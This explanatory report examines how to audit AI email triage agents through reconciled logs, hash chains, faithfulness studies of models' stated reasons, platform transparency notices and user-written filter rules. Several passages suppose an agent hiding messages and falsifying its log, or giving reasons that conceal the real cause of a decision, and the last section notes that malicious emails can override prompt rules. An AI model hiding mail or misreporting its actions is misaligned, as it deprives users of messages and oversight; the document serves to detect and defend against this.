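The log doesn't need to store the sender or subject line. The email program can look them up in the mailbox when the user opens the log, as long as the message still exists.

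The mail server should open a log entry for every message on arrival, and the email program should fill in what happened to it. An entry still blank at the end of the day points to a message that nobody has accounted for. A log of the agent's actions alone would miss an email left out of a summary, because leaving it out involves no action.

A log should also record the details of each action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a draft internet standard on agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not specifics such as an email's recipient. The equivalent in an inbox would be an entry that reads "archived an email" without identifying which one.

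### Finding four missing messages

The example mailbox receives 3,600 messages in 30 days. If the log is complete, the number of messages the server accepted equals the number shown plus the number logged as discarded. If the agent reports 600 shown and 2,996 discarded, the total is 3,596, so four messages are missing.

Software should then compare the two lists by identifier, because totals can match by accident. If the agent had left out four emails but listed four others twice, it would still have reported 3,600. Comparing the lists finds the four missing emails, and the user can open them.

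The four may have innocent explanations. Perhaps two arrived just before midnight on the last day and the agent processed them the next morning, while the user deleted the other two on a phone before the agent ran. Zhao describes a similar made-up teaching example, in which a mail gateway shows four emails sent from an agent's account but the agent's log lists three. Zhao leaves open who sent the fourth, since a person might have used the same account.

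The server's count has to come from outside the agent. The agent's log could be identical in two months even if, in one of them, the agent hid a lawyer's letter and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must judge both months the same way, so they can't certify that either log is complete. Zhao proves a general version of this argument.

The number of emails shown also needs to come from a source other than the agent, which could otherwise report an email as shown when it never reached the screen. The email program that displays the summary can record which messages the summary links to, but this still misses cases where the summary leaves out part of a message.

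Experiments provide good evidence for keeping a second record, although the evidence comes from coding agents. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified copy of one widely used coding agent saved records that lacked some of the model's requests, and nothing in those records revealed the gaps.

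The researchers then kept a ledger outside the agent's software and compared it with the agent's record in both directions. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A panel of people reading carefully did much worse in an earlier set of runs, noticing 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagging 10% of the unaltered ones.

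A serious weakness of reconciliation is that an agent can hide the lawyer's letter by logging it as "archived, low priority", and the totals will still balance. A user who is expecting the letter can search the log for its sender, but otherwise finding it among 3,000 entries takes luck or a random sample. Patterns are easier to find, as they are in a junk folder, because the email program can group discards by sender.

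### Who should keep the count?

Google runs both Gmail's mail server and AI Inbox. A count from the server would expose a software fault or a model that hid messages on its own, provided the model couldn't change the server's records. It wouldn't reliably expose anything Google itself wanted to hide. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that the operator runs still requires users to trust the operator.

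Users can improve on this by having a separate email program save the list of message identifiers on their own device. Google would still supply the list but couldn't quietly revise it later. Users would need the sender's records to catch a message that Google withheld from the start.

A small company's agent may use another company's model, in which case any records the model provider keeps can also be used to check the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched their own ledger. For email, though, this would mean that a third company was storing the user's private messages.

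### Why web searches can't be reconciled

When an agent searches the web, the search service might return ten results, of which the agent uses three. As with email, the service can record all ten, and the agent can account for the seven it didn't use.

Nobody has a full list of the pages that a search service could have returned. If the service returns ten results and ranks a critical article eleventh, the agent never receives the article and can't log it. The log would still account for all ten results. The agent also chooses the search terms, so it could avoid most of the warnings about a medicine by searching for "benefits of" it, without discarding anything. A log of web searches should therefore include the exact queries, so that the user can at least repeat them.

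Whether software can account for every news item depends on the source. If the user subscribes to five newspapers' feeds, each feed is a finite list that software can check against the log. If the agent searches the open web for news, it has no such list, as with any other web search.

### How chained hashes protect a log

Someone could still change the log after the monthly count. An append-only log is meant to prevent this by letting software add entries but never change or remove them. Chained hashes make it possible to detect violations of that rule.

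A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing a single character produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents are allowed to do, chains its log entries as follows:

1. The software gives each new entry the next number in the sequence.
2. It copies the previous entry's hash into the new entry.
3. It computes the new entry's own hash from the copied hash, the number and the content.

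If someone later changes entry 40 from "archived" to "shown", its hash will no longer match the copy in entry 41. They could hide the change by recomputing entry 41 and everything after it, which takes a computer moments, so somebody else needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the user's phone saves that hash every evening, a recomputed chain won't match the saved copy.

The phone should save the number of entries too. *BioFirewall* (2026), which uses a chained log for biosecurity screening, explains that cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. It recommends keeping both the latest hash and the entry count outside the log.

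With those precautions, the chain proves that nobody has altered the entries that existed when the phone saved the hash, but not that those entries were true when the software wrote them. If the agent records a hidden email as "shown", the chain will preserve the false entry.

Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's software, then making the software omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but the outside ledger exposed every falsehood.

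Chained hashes also can't show that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a more elaborate system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### Do a model's stated reasons match its decisions?

Users would probably read the stated reason before the log's other fields, but recent research is mixed on whether such reasons describe what drove the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied a task close to triage, in which seven models screened job, loan and university applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, such as a pronoun or a sentence about religion. When the decision changed, they checked whether the model had cited that detail in its reasoning.

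In one study, models often didn't mention a factor that had changed their decisions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. The study found other unmentioned influences, including writing formality and English proficiency. The effects in hiring were small, at about 3 to 5 points, and models did cite many of the other factors tested. Still, an inbox agent with a similar bias could rank clumsily written emails lower and give "no action needed" as the reason every time.

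Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so investigators can examine that reasoning as well as the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 of these models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, then looked at the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
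| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share mentioned only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which misses paraphrases, and a quiz with planted hints is an artificial test. But a log's reason field is more like the answer than like the thinking, so it may leave out influences that appear in the thinking. The thinking is also incomplete. Young cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models mentioned some types of hint they had used as little as 25% of the time.

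Stated reasons can also be wrong about the text. In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, small open models chose between short profiles and explained what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain what the model said was missing. Rastogi also added the supposedly missing fact to test whether the model would change its choice. In one of three experiments, this clearly had a greater effect than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile, but the other two didn't confirm the result.

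The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain decisions on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11–37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer. However, 5–15% of the models' own explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

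It isn't clear that bigger models will solve this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size in two families of open models, but they saw no clear trend among commercial ones. The two studies measured faithfulness differently, which may explain the disagreement.

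These studies show that the action and the reason deserve different levels of trust, but none of them tested email, so their percentages don't give error rates for an inbox. Anyone with access to the mailbox can check whether the clinic's email is in the archive. The patient can also open it and see that "no change to appointment" is false. But if the reason had been "automated message from an infrequent sender", it could have been true and still have had nothing to do with the decision.

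The log should therefore distinguish a model's decisions from those made by a fixed rule. If ordinary software archived a message because the user had muted the thread, the rule is the actual cause. For a model's decision, the log could label the reason as the model's own explanation and require it to cite something in the email, so the user can at least check the facts.

### What developers and the AI Act provide

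In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that the companies running AI agents and the services those agents use should each log some of the inputs and outputs. For email, the mail service would keep the second log. They wanted logs mainly to help investigators trace harm after an incident and to help researchers and regulators understand how people use agents. They also warned that an agent might subtly favour its developer, which could take years of records to detect.

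Developers provide only part of such a log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of December 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six showed only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have logs that their makers don't describe publicly. Even a detailed trace of actions might omit the emails that an agent read and ignored.

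The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to Zhao, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

An ordinary agent that sorts a person's private email almost certainly falls outside the duty, because that isn't one of the listed uses. An employer's agent that filters job applications could fall within it, even if the applications arrive by email, because recruitment is on the list. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent. A recruiter's system could keep logs and still lack the independent count needed to show that it had considered every application.

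### The privacy cost of a second record

A discard log reveals a lot about its owner even without the text of any email. An employer with access to the account, or a partner who knew the password, could learn from the log that the owner received 12 messages from a divorce lawyer in March, even after the owner had deleted them. Chan and colleagues warn that records of what an agent does may amount to records about its user, and may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

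A complete second record can be larger than the original. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, and their actual version took up 2.78 times as much. For email, that would mean a second mailbox to protect. Reconciliation would need less than 2 MB for a month's 3,600 entries, at about 500 bytes each. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can see it and how long it is kept.

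Even short entries can reveal private information. An identifier often includes the sender's domain, and a reason such as "routine letter from the fertility clinic" reveals as much as a subject line. The copy held outside the mailbox could replace each identifier with a hash, and the two lists could still be compared. The reasons could stay in the user's account.

Erasing old entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the private content and computing each entry's hash from a digest of it, so software can erase the content without breaking the chain. The log still proves that the agent made a decision, but it no longer holds a readable record of what the message contained.

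It is harder to decide how long to keep the full entries. The patient in the doctor's letter example needed them within two weeks, but someone who suspects that an agent has been hiding a competitor's offers might need a year's worth. A reasonable default would be to erase the reasons after 90 days and the bare entries after a year, with a button that lets the user erase either sooner. The divorce lawyer's client may well want to use that button, but doing so would also destroy the evidence of any messages the agent had hidden.

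## Do published criteria and "why am I seeing this" notices describe the real filter?

A discard log could give a reason for every email, but most companies explain their filters in broader terms, or only for items that people can see. A general statement of criteria describes how a whole system ranks items. For example, Google listed frequent correspondence among the signs that a sender matters. An item notice explains why one post, video or ad appeared, usually behind a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" A why-not explanation tells a reader why something didn't appear.

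The patient whose clinic's email went missing needs a why-not explanation, which seems to be the rarest kind. Spam folders and quarantines give reasons for the messages they hold, but the Facebook and TikTok notices that researchers have tested cover only items on the screen, partly because the button has to sit beside a visible item. The number of omitted items is another obstacle. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens its main feed, and nobody would read a reason for each one it left out. An agent that discards 100 emails a day could more easily answer a question about one of them, if the user knew to ask.

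### Notices on Facebook and TikTok

Ads are a good place to test item notices because an advertiser knows whom it asked to reach. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) placed their own ads on Facebook and compared the audience they had chosen with the reason Facebook gave for showing each ad. They recruited 35 people, mainly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded each ad and its notice. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of these people.

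Facebook never cited more than one targeting attribute in a notice, although 79 of the campaigns used two or three. When two attributes were of the same type, it cited the more common one in all 52 notices collected. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned only video games. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone has, such as using a mobile device.

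Facebook's notices also included possible criteria that the advertiser hadn't chosen. The researchers set no location in 65 campaigns, but in every notice Facebook suggested that they might want to reach people in the user's current location. The researchers didn't think Facebook meant to mislead anyone.

These results describe Facebook in 2018, and Facebook's AI has since taken over more of the targeting. A triage agent also has no advertiser who could reveal the true criteria. But an agent could easily give the same kind of partial reason for discarding an email, such as "automated message", which also fits many emails it shows the user.

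Some of TikTok's notices were plainly wrong. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) collected notices with automated test accounts for *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. People can catch this kind of mistake themselves, since they know whether they have commented. An email user could likewise check "you rarely reply to this sender" against the sent folder.

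The 34% figure may no longer be accurate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly.

A newer technique, cloning test accounts, could test such notices more precisely. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned TikTok accounts by replaying one account's viewing history on another, and found that the feed treated the copies alike. They then used clones to check whether the "Not Interested" button does what its label suggests, in 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced unwanted videos, usually by more than skipping them did. But the topic often took over the feeds again when accounts went back to watching it, so the button does not work as a lasting instruction. Researchers could test a notice about comments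 by having one clone comment on videos while the other does not, then checking whether their feeds diverge.

### What X's ranking code revealed

A code release could show readers more than a notice because they can inspect part of the filter itself. X, then called Twitter, released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that code was mostly "smoke and mirrors" without the training data.

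Readers learned how X scored posts. The system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If we ignore other reactions, a post with a 4% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.59. It ranks above a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 70% chance of a like, which scores 0.485.

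In August 2026 X published weights for its newer system, in which a reply has a weight of only 5. If the weight of a like were still 0.5, the scores in the example would be 0.25 and 0.40, and the post with more likes would rank first. With the weights public, anyone can work out the effect of such a change, but not why the model predicted a 4% chance of a reply.

Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Requiring a minimum predicted level of replies and quotes worked much better. They could not have run this test from a general statement about "relevance". But they had to supply their own data, so the simulation can't show how X's live system treated a particular post.

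Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version of the code, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they reached something X hadn't published. They found 13 of these, including the ranking models.

| Part of the filter | What the 2025 code shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | It drops posts more than 48 hours old | Nothing |
| Ranking weights | There are 30, each with a default of 0.0 | The values X actually uses |
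| Spam filter | It removes posts that X's language model, Grok, labels as spam | What Grok counts as spam, and whether X has turned the filter on |
| Paid verification | The ranking model takes it into account | How much it raises or lowers a score |

The version history showed that in 2023 the code multiplied the scores of accounts that paid for verification by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 those boosts no longer ran, though some of the old code remained. Bekavac and Mayer warn that leftover code can lead auditors to report on mechanisms the platform no longer uses. Outsiders also can't confirm that the platform runs the code it publishes.

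In January 2026 X published a separate repository, and Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land. A copy of the project's notes, X (2026), describes a May update that added a small trained model so that readers could run the ranking from start to finish. The filters listed in the notes include ones for muted keywords and posts already seen. According to the notes, X has also removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on a Grok-based model to determine relevance, which leaves readers with fewer explicit criteria to inspect.

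The spam filter is the closest parallel to a triage agent because a language model makes the judgement in both cases. A label's name may reveal little about what the model or the company puts under it. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, that someone posted online in September 2026. The software identified certain web addresses to the agent as part of a "safety blocklist", which included nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com. Meta may have had an ordinary reason for blocking them, but "safety" is a poor description of three large news organisations. A user who asked Muse why its news summary had left out these sites might get "safety" as the answer.

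A triage agent's own code could be even less informative, since it may consist of little more than a language model and a page of instructions. But email users, unlike X's readers, already have the data. If the agent uses an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, the patient could run it on the clinic's email, change one detail and run it again. Each version would need several runs, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

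### Why one person can't verify an explanation

Most people can't rerun the model, because it runs on a company's servers. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a person in this position can't verify a single explanation, however reasonable it seems. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason, such as their white shoes. A dishonest service could do this automatically:

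1. It makes the real decision, using the criterion it wants to hide.
2. It finds a rule that ignores the hidden criterion but gives the same answer in this one case.
3. It presents that rule as the explanation.

The rejected guest can confirm that the shoes are white and that the explanation fits the refusal. A suitable rule always exists because, at the extreme, the service could invent one that refuses only this guest. Many less suspicious rules would also fit, since for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that ignore the hidden criterion give the required answer in any one case.

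Le Merrer and Trédan's argument covers any criterion that a service prefers not to disclose, even a legal one, so it also applies to an agent that buries a competitor's offers or a critical news story.

### Comparing two emails

Comparing several explanations can expose the lie. If a guest is told he was turned away for his white shoes, then sees someone else walk in wearing white shoes, he knows the shoes weren't the full reason. Suppose these two emails reach the same tenant on the same day.

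| | Tenants' association | Landlord's management company |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to every flat in the building | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for a reply | No | No |
| What the agent did | Archived it | Showed it |
| Reason given | "Bulk message, no reply needed" | None |

If that reason were enough to archive the association's email, the agent would have archived the company's email too, so the explanation must be incomplete. The contradiction doesn't show what is missing. It could be deliberate suppression, or perhaps the tenant opens more of the company's emails.

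Le Merrer and Trédan proved that if a hidden criterion affects decisions, at least one contradictory pair must exist. Finding one can take a lot of work. They trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and replaced some customers' sensitive attributes with those of others. Replacing all four attributes (employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status) changed 4.25% of the decisions, while replacing only sex and personal status changed 0.27%.

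At the percentages they report, a tester would need about 107 pairs to be 99% sure of finding a contradiction when all four attributes vary, and about 1,700 when only sex and personal status do. They published these figures as 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9% confidence. Most users wouldn't try even 107 pairs, and a service can block people who send too many queries.

A dishonest operator could also make contradictions harder to find by giving narrower reasons. "Bulk message from a sender you rarely open" might fit the association's email but not the company's, and every added detail leaves fewer emails to compare. The agent could also give reasons that depend on the day's other emails. If it shows 20 emails a day, "less important than today's other messages" could be true of an email on Monday and false of an identical one on Tuesday. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that their test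 doesn't apply to recommenders, because recommending one item doesn't imply rejecting another.

### One innocent rule for every decision

An operator that invents a new reason for each email risks contradicting itself. It could instead fit a model that looks unbiased to all the decisions of its biased filter, then present that model as the explanation. Researchers call this fairwashing.

*Fairwashing* (2019) showed that software can make a biased model look fair. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of simple rules that closely match the model's decisions but score well on a measure of fairness. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it as a member of the preferred group.

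Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that these innocent models could justify a biased model's later decisions as well as the ones they were built to explain, and that the technique transferred to other models. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

The innocent rule wouldn't have to match every decision a triage agent makes. Suppose the operator announces that the agent archives bulk mail from senders the user hasn't answered in a year and shows everything else. If this matches what happened to 3,564 of the 3,600 messages in the example mailbox that month, the rule is 99% accurate, but the 36 exceptions could include all nine emails from a tenants' association, even though the user replied to the association last week.

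Ordinary software could find those exceptions by applying the announced rule to every message and comparing the results with what the agent did. The user would then read at most 36 emails instead of 3,000. Like reconciling a log, this requires a full list of what came in, but it also requires a rule precise enough for software to apply. "Senders who matter to you" is too vague.

### Claims that someone can disprove

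Published criteria and notices are still useful because people can check a specific claim and find that it is false. Mousavi and colleagues caught TikTok's mistake by checking its claim about what an account had done. They could not have checked a notice that said only "recommended for you".

Bekavac and Mayer tested a similar claim in X's code. According to a comment there, Grok's label for a post's political leaning is only for tracking and doesn't affect recommendations. They found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they couldn't see X's live settings or where the recorded labels end up. They could at least use the claim to list records for researchers to request.

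Regulators can act on misleading claims too. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, according to Bekavac and Mayer. One was the design of the blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified an account when the user only had to pay. The decision didn't concern ranking, but Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, so regulators can compare those statements with how the systems behave.

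A company that can be fined for a false statement has a reason to write a vague one. "We prioritise what matters to you" is almost impossible to disprove. "We always show you messages from anyone you've written to in the past 90 days" would be false as soon as the agent archived one such message, and the user's own software could check for that. To enforce the criteria, a regulator would have to require statements this specific, and even then this promise would protect only senders the user had recently written to.

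## Can users set the filter rules themselves?

Users can also set their own criteria, as specific as they like. They can write explicit rules, let the filter learn from what they open and reply to, or describe what they want to a language model in ordinary words. The three methods lead to different mistakes, some much easier to find than others.

### Explicit rules

Guenther and Showalter (2008), in *Sieve*, define a standard language for email rules. Each rule pairs a test, such as whether the sender's address contains a certain word, with an action: keep the message, file it in a folder, forward it or discard it. This one archives newsletters:

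```
require "fileinto";
if exists "List-Unsubscribe" {
   fileinto "Archive";
}
```

"List-Unsubscribe" is a normally hidden line that bulk senders add so that mail programs can offer an unsubscribe button.

Sieve has no loops or functions, so users can't write anything more complicated or dangerous than a simple filter. Earlier systems had shown that "cases tend to be missed in scripts", so Sieve software keeps any message that no rule deals with. If a rule causes an error, the software must keep the message and notify the user. The discard action is riskier because it throws mail away silently. Guenther and Showalter worried that someone might find a student's unattended computer and replace the filter with the word "discard". They therefore let mail systems keep discarded messages and refuse filters that throw out everything.

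Gmail users fill in a form instead of writing code. According to Google's *Create rules to filter your emails*, they can click "Search" before saving a filter to see which existing emails match it. Users rarely get this chance to catch a false discard before it happens. For example, a patient about to archive every email containing the word "unsubscribe" might spot a clinic's old notices in the results. Users can also export their filters as a text file to keep a dated copy or share the rules.

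### Learning from behaviour

Gmail's Priority Inbox, launched in 2010, was an early filter that learned what matters to each user. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) explains that it predicted how likely the user was to act on an email within a set period, for example by opening or answering it. It used several hundred clues, such as how much of the sender's mail the user had read. Gmail added the scores from two models, one trained on everyone's mail and one on the user's own, and marked the email as important if the total passed that user's threshold.

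The predictions were right about 80% of the time. On 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand, the error rate was 45% with the shared model alone, 38% with personal models and 31% with personal thresholds as well. These emails were hard cases, since people mostly mark an email to correct a mistake. The false-negative rate (important mail that the system missed) was three to four times the false-positive rate. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these apparent misses were correct, because people open mail that they would admit isn't important.

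The training method counted an email as unimportant if the user had a chance to see it but didn't act on it, a weakness that matters more for a triage agent. The system apparently judged whether the user had that chance by when they were last active in Gmail. A user who was online but never scrolled down to the clinic's notice would therefore have trained the model to treat such notices as unimportant. Accuracy was 2 or 3% higher among people who actively used Priority Inbox, which the researchers attribute to presentation bias, the effect of the display on users.

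Old decisions were also hard to rerun, because Google kept updating the models and, to protect privacy, deleted the data extracted from each message after training.

### Five emails, three filters

Commercial triage agents now accept plain-language instructions. According to the product documentation *How triage works*, alfred_ archives newsletters automatically, and users can change its behaviour by chatting with it. Telling it to "always surface emails from" a certain address creates a persistent rule, while telling it "I needed to see that one" only changes how it weighs similar signals next time. A user could easily make the second kind of comment and think they had set a rule.

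The table lists five invented emails to a user who wants to stop seeing newsletters. The user would want all of them except the shop's offers. The second column follows from the Sieve rule above, and the last two are guesses about how such systems would behave.

| Email | Sieve rule | Learning from behaviour | "Hide newsletters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's weekly offers, which the user opens out of habit | Archived | Shown | Archived |
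| The clinic's notice of a changed appointment, sent with bulk-mail software | Archived | Uncertain, because the clinic rarely writes | Shown |
| The tenants' association's newsletter, which the user seldom opens, with Friday's vote in the fourth paragraph | Archived | Archived | Could go either way |
| "Our family newsletter", which a close friend sends to 12 people from an ordinary account | Shown | Shown | Could go either way |
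| A stranger's offer of paid work on a newsletter | Shown | Probably archived, because there is no history | Probably shown |

The Sieve rule gets the clinic and the tenants' association wrong, but anyone can run it again on the same five emails and get the same answer. The user can also list everything it archived, find the clinic there and add an exception. (The rule can still change its effect if the sender changes something. If the friend moves her family news to a mailing service, the rule will start archiving it.)

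The language model handles the clinic's email better because it can distinguish an appointment notice from a newsletter. For the association's email, it has to decide whether the user meant the format or the content. It might archive March's issue and show April's, or change its answer after the operator updates it. The user couldn't explain the difference by rereading the instruction, because the instruction would be the same.

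### How well do people describe what they want?

Language models make filters quicker to write. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to filter comments on YouTube videos about gun control. Each participant first created an answer key by sorting 100 comments into "keep" and "remove". They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in which they labelled examples, wrote keyword rules or prompted a language model.

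The prompts' recall, the share of unwanted comments they removed, was 23 percentage points higher than the rules'. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, didn't differ significantly. On average, 35 of a participant's 100 comments were unwanted, so the prompts caught roughly eight more. But overall accuracy was almost identical, so the prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. One participant didn't mind losing some harmless posts because the feed would always supply others. That reasoning doesn't apply to email, where no other message would replace the clinic's notice.

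The prompts improved little after the first five minutes, by which time they had reached, on average, 95% of their best combined score for precision and recall. Participants tended to add descriptions of new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the ones they had. They also struggled to understand the model, which removed "Jessica is the best" and kept a comment that someone had pasted in as an example of what to remove. The model dated from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. No tool was a clear favourite, and some participants preferred rules because they could see how the rules worked.

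Asking people questions can help them notice what they left out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a custom feed for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, borderline topics and tone. In that group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% the one based on their own description, and 23% were neutral. The other half rewrote their descriptions using written advice on what to consider, and their preferences split almost evenly. An email agent could likewise ask whether a newsletter counts if it comes from an organisation the user belongs to.

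Participants rated only the top 20 posts in each feed, chosen from a pool of at least 10,000. The study therefore shows that interviews improved what people saw, but not whether they reduced the number of wanted posts people missed.

### When a dislike spreads

A language model can also apply an instruction too broadly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this over-association in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In their example, a user objects to the anxiety caused by technology promotion, and the filter blocks a neutral explanation of how a technology developed. In an inbox, the rule "hide anything that pressures me to buy" could block an insurer's reminder that a policy expires on Friday.

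They tested several filters on 473 deliberately confusing posts from two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu. Their own system has one model describe the picture and another judge the post. The second model may block a post only if explicit facts in the text or picture match the user's rule.

| Filter | Unwanted posts blocked, out of 92 | Harmless posts blocked, out of 381 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 19 | 63 |
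| One language model, text only | 68 | 202 |
| One language model, text and pictures | 80 | 324 |
| The new system without pictures | 13 | 6 |
| The full new system | 80 | 52 |

The full system blocked 74.3% fewer harmless posts than the text-only model, but 52 of its 132 blocks (about 39%) were still wrong. Ordinary mail should be easier to filter, because the researchers picked these posts to cause mistakes. The labels used to score the system are also uncertain, since the two experts who assigned them disagreed on 100 posts and settled those by discussion.

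The version without pictures is relevant to email, which is mostly text. It rarely blocked anything harmless, but it missed 79 of the 92 unwanted posts. Some posts were chosen for the test because they paired harmless text with an unwanted picture, so a text-only email filter might miss fewer. Even if it didn't, a user who fears losing the clinic's notice might accept many extra newsletters to have so few false discards.

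Zhang and colleagues also had 19 people use the system for seven days and report a precision of 96%. They counted every block that nobody appealed as correct, so a false discard that the user overlooked would have raised the score. They say a random audit afterwards supported the measure. One of the 746 rules caused 43% of the appeals. Because the system recorded which rule triggered each block, its maintainers could find and repair it.

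Instructions can also weaken over time. Zhang and colleagues let users adjust the weight of their interests with sliders, but each update multiplies the adjustment by 0.65, so only about 12% of it is left after five updates. They chose this design to stop a passing mood from shaping the feed permanently, but in an inbox it would gradually undo a user's decision to see more from the tenants' association. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI, includes a test of whether a feed system keeps following a request to show more or less of a topic. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes an editable log of past instructions, with "up" and "down" controls beside each one in case its effect on the feed is too weak or too strong. An email user could use such a log to find a forgotten "hide newsletters" instruction from last year.

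### Rules that the model can't override

A mixed design lets users set fixed rules for the mail that matters most while a model ranks the rest. Gmail offered a version of this in Priority Inbox, whose users could set up filters to mark certain mail as important every time (Aberdeen, 2010). Correcting an email by hand had less effect than a filter, because it only gave the model a stronger training example and, if the user made several corrections in the same direction, moved the threshold for importance.

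A language model can help write the fixed rules without enforcing them. In Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, users build Bluesky feeds this way:

1. The user types a request in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns it into proposed rules.
3. The user accepts or rejects each rule.
4. Ordinary code applies the accepted rules and ranks the posts.

An early version matched only authors and keywords, and one of its seven testers wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that captured it. The researchers then had a language model label each post with topics that the rules could use. The rules now depend partly on the model's interpretation, so a wrong label can trigger one. To reduce this risk, the researchers required a closer match for rules that hide posts than for rules that promote them. An overly broad hiding rule is harder to notice because users don't see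 the posts it removes.

Rules such as "always show mail from my clinic" and "never delete anything" are guarantees only if ordinary code enforces them. A rule in a prompt influences the model's output, but so does other text, including strangers' emails. The model might follow the rule in every test and then break it when an unusual or malicious message arrives. Code that compares the sender's address with a list isn't affected by the message's text. Neither is a block on the agent's permission to delete.

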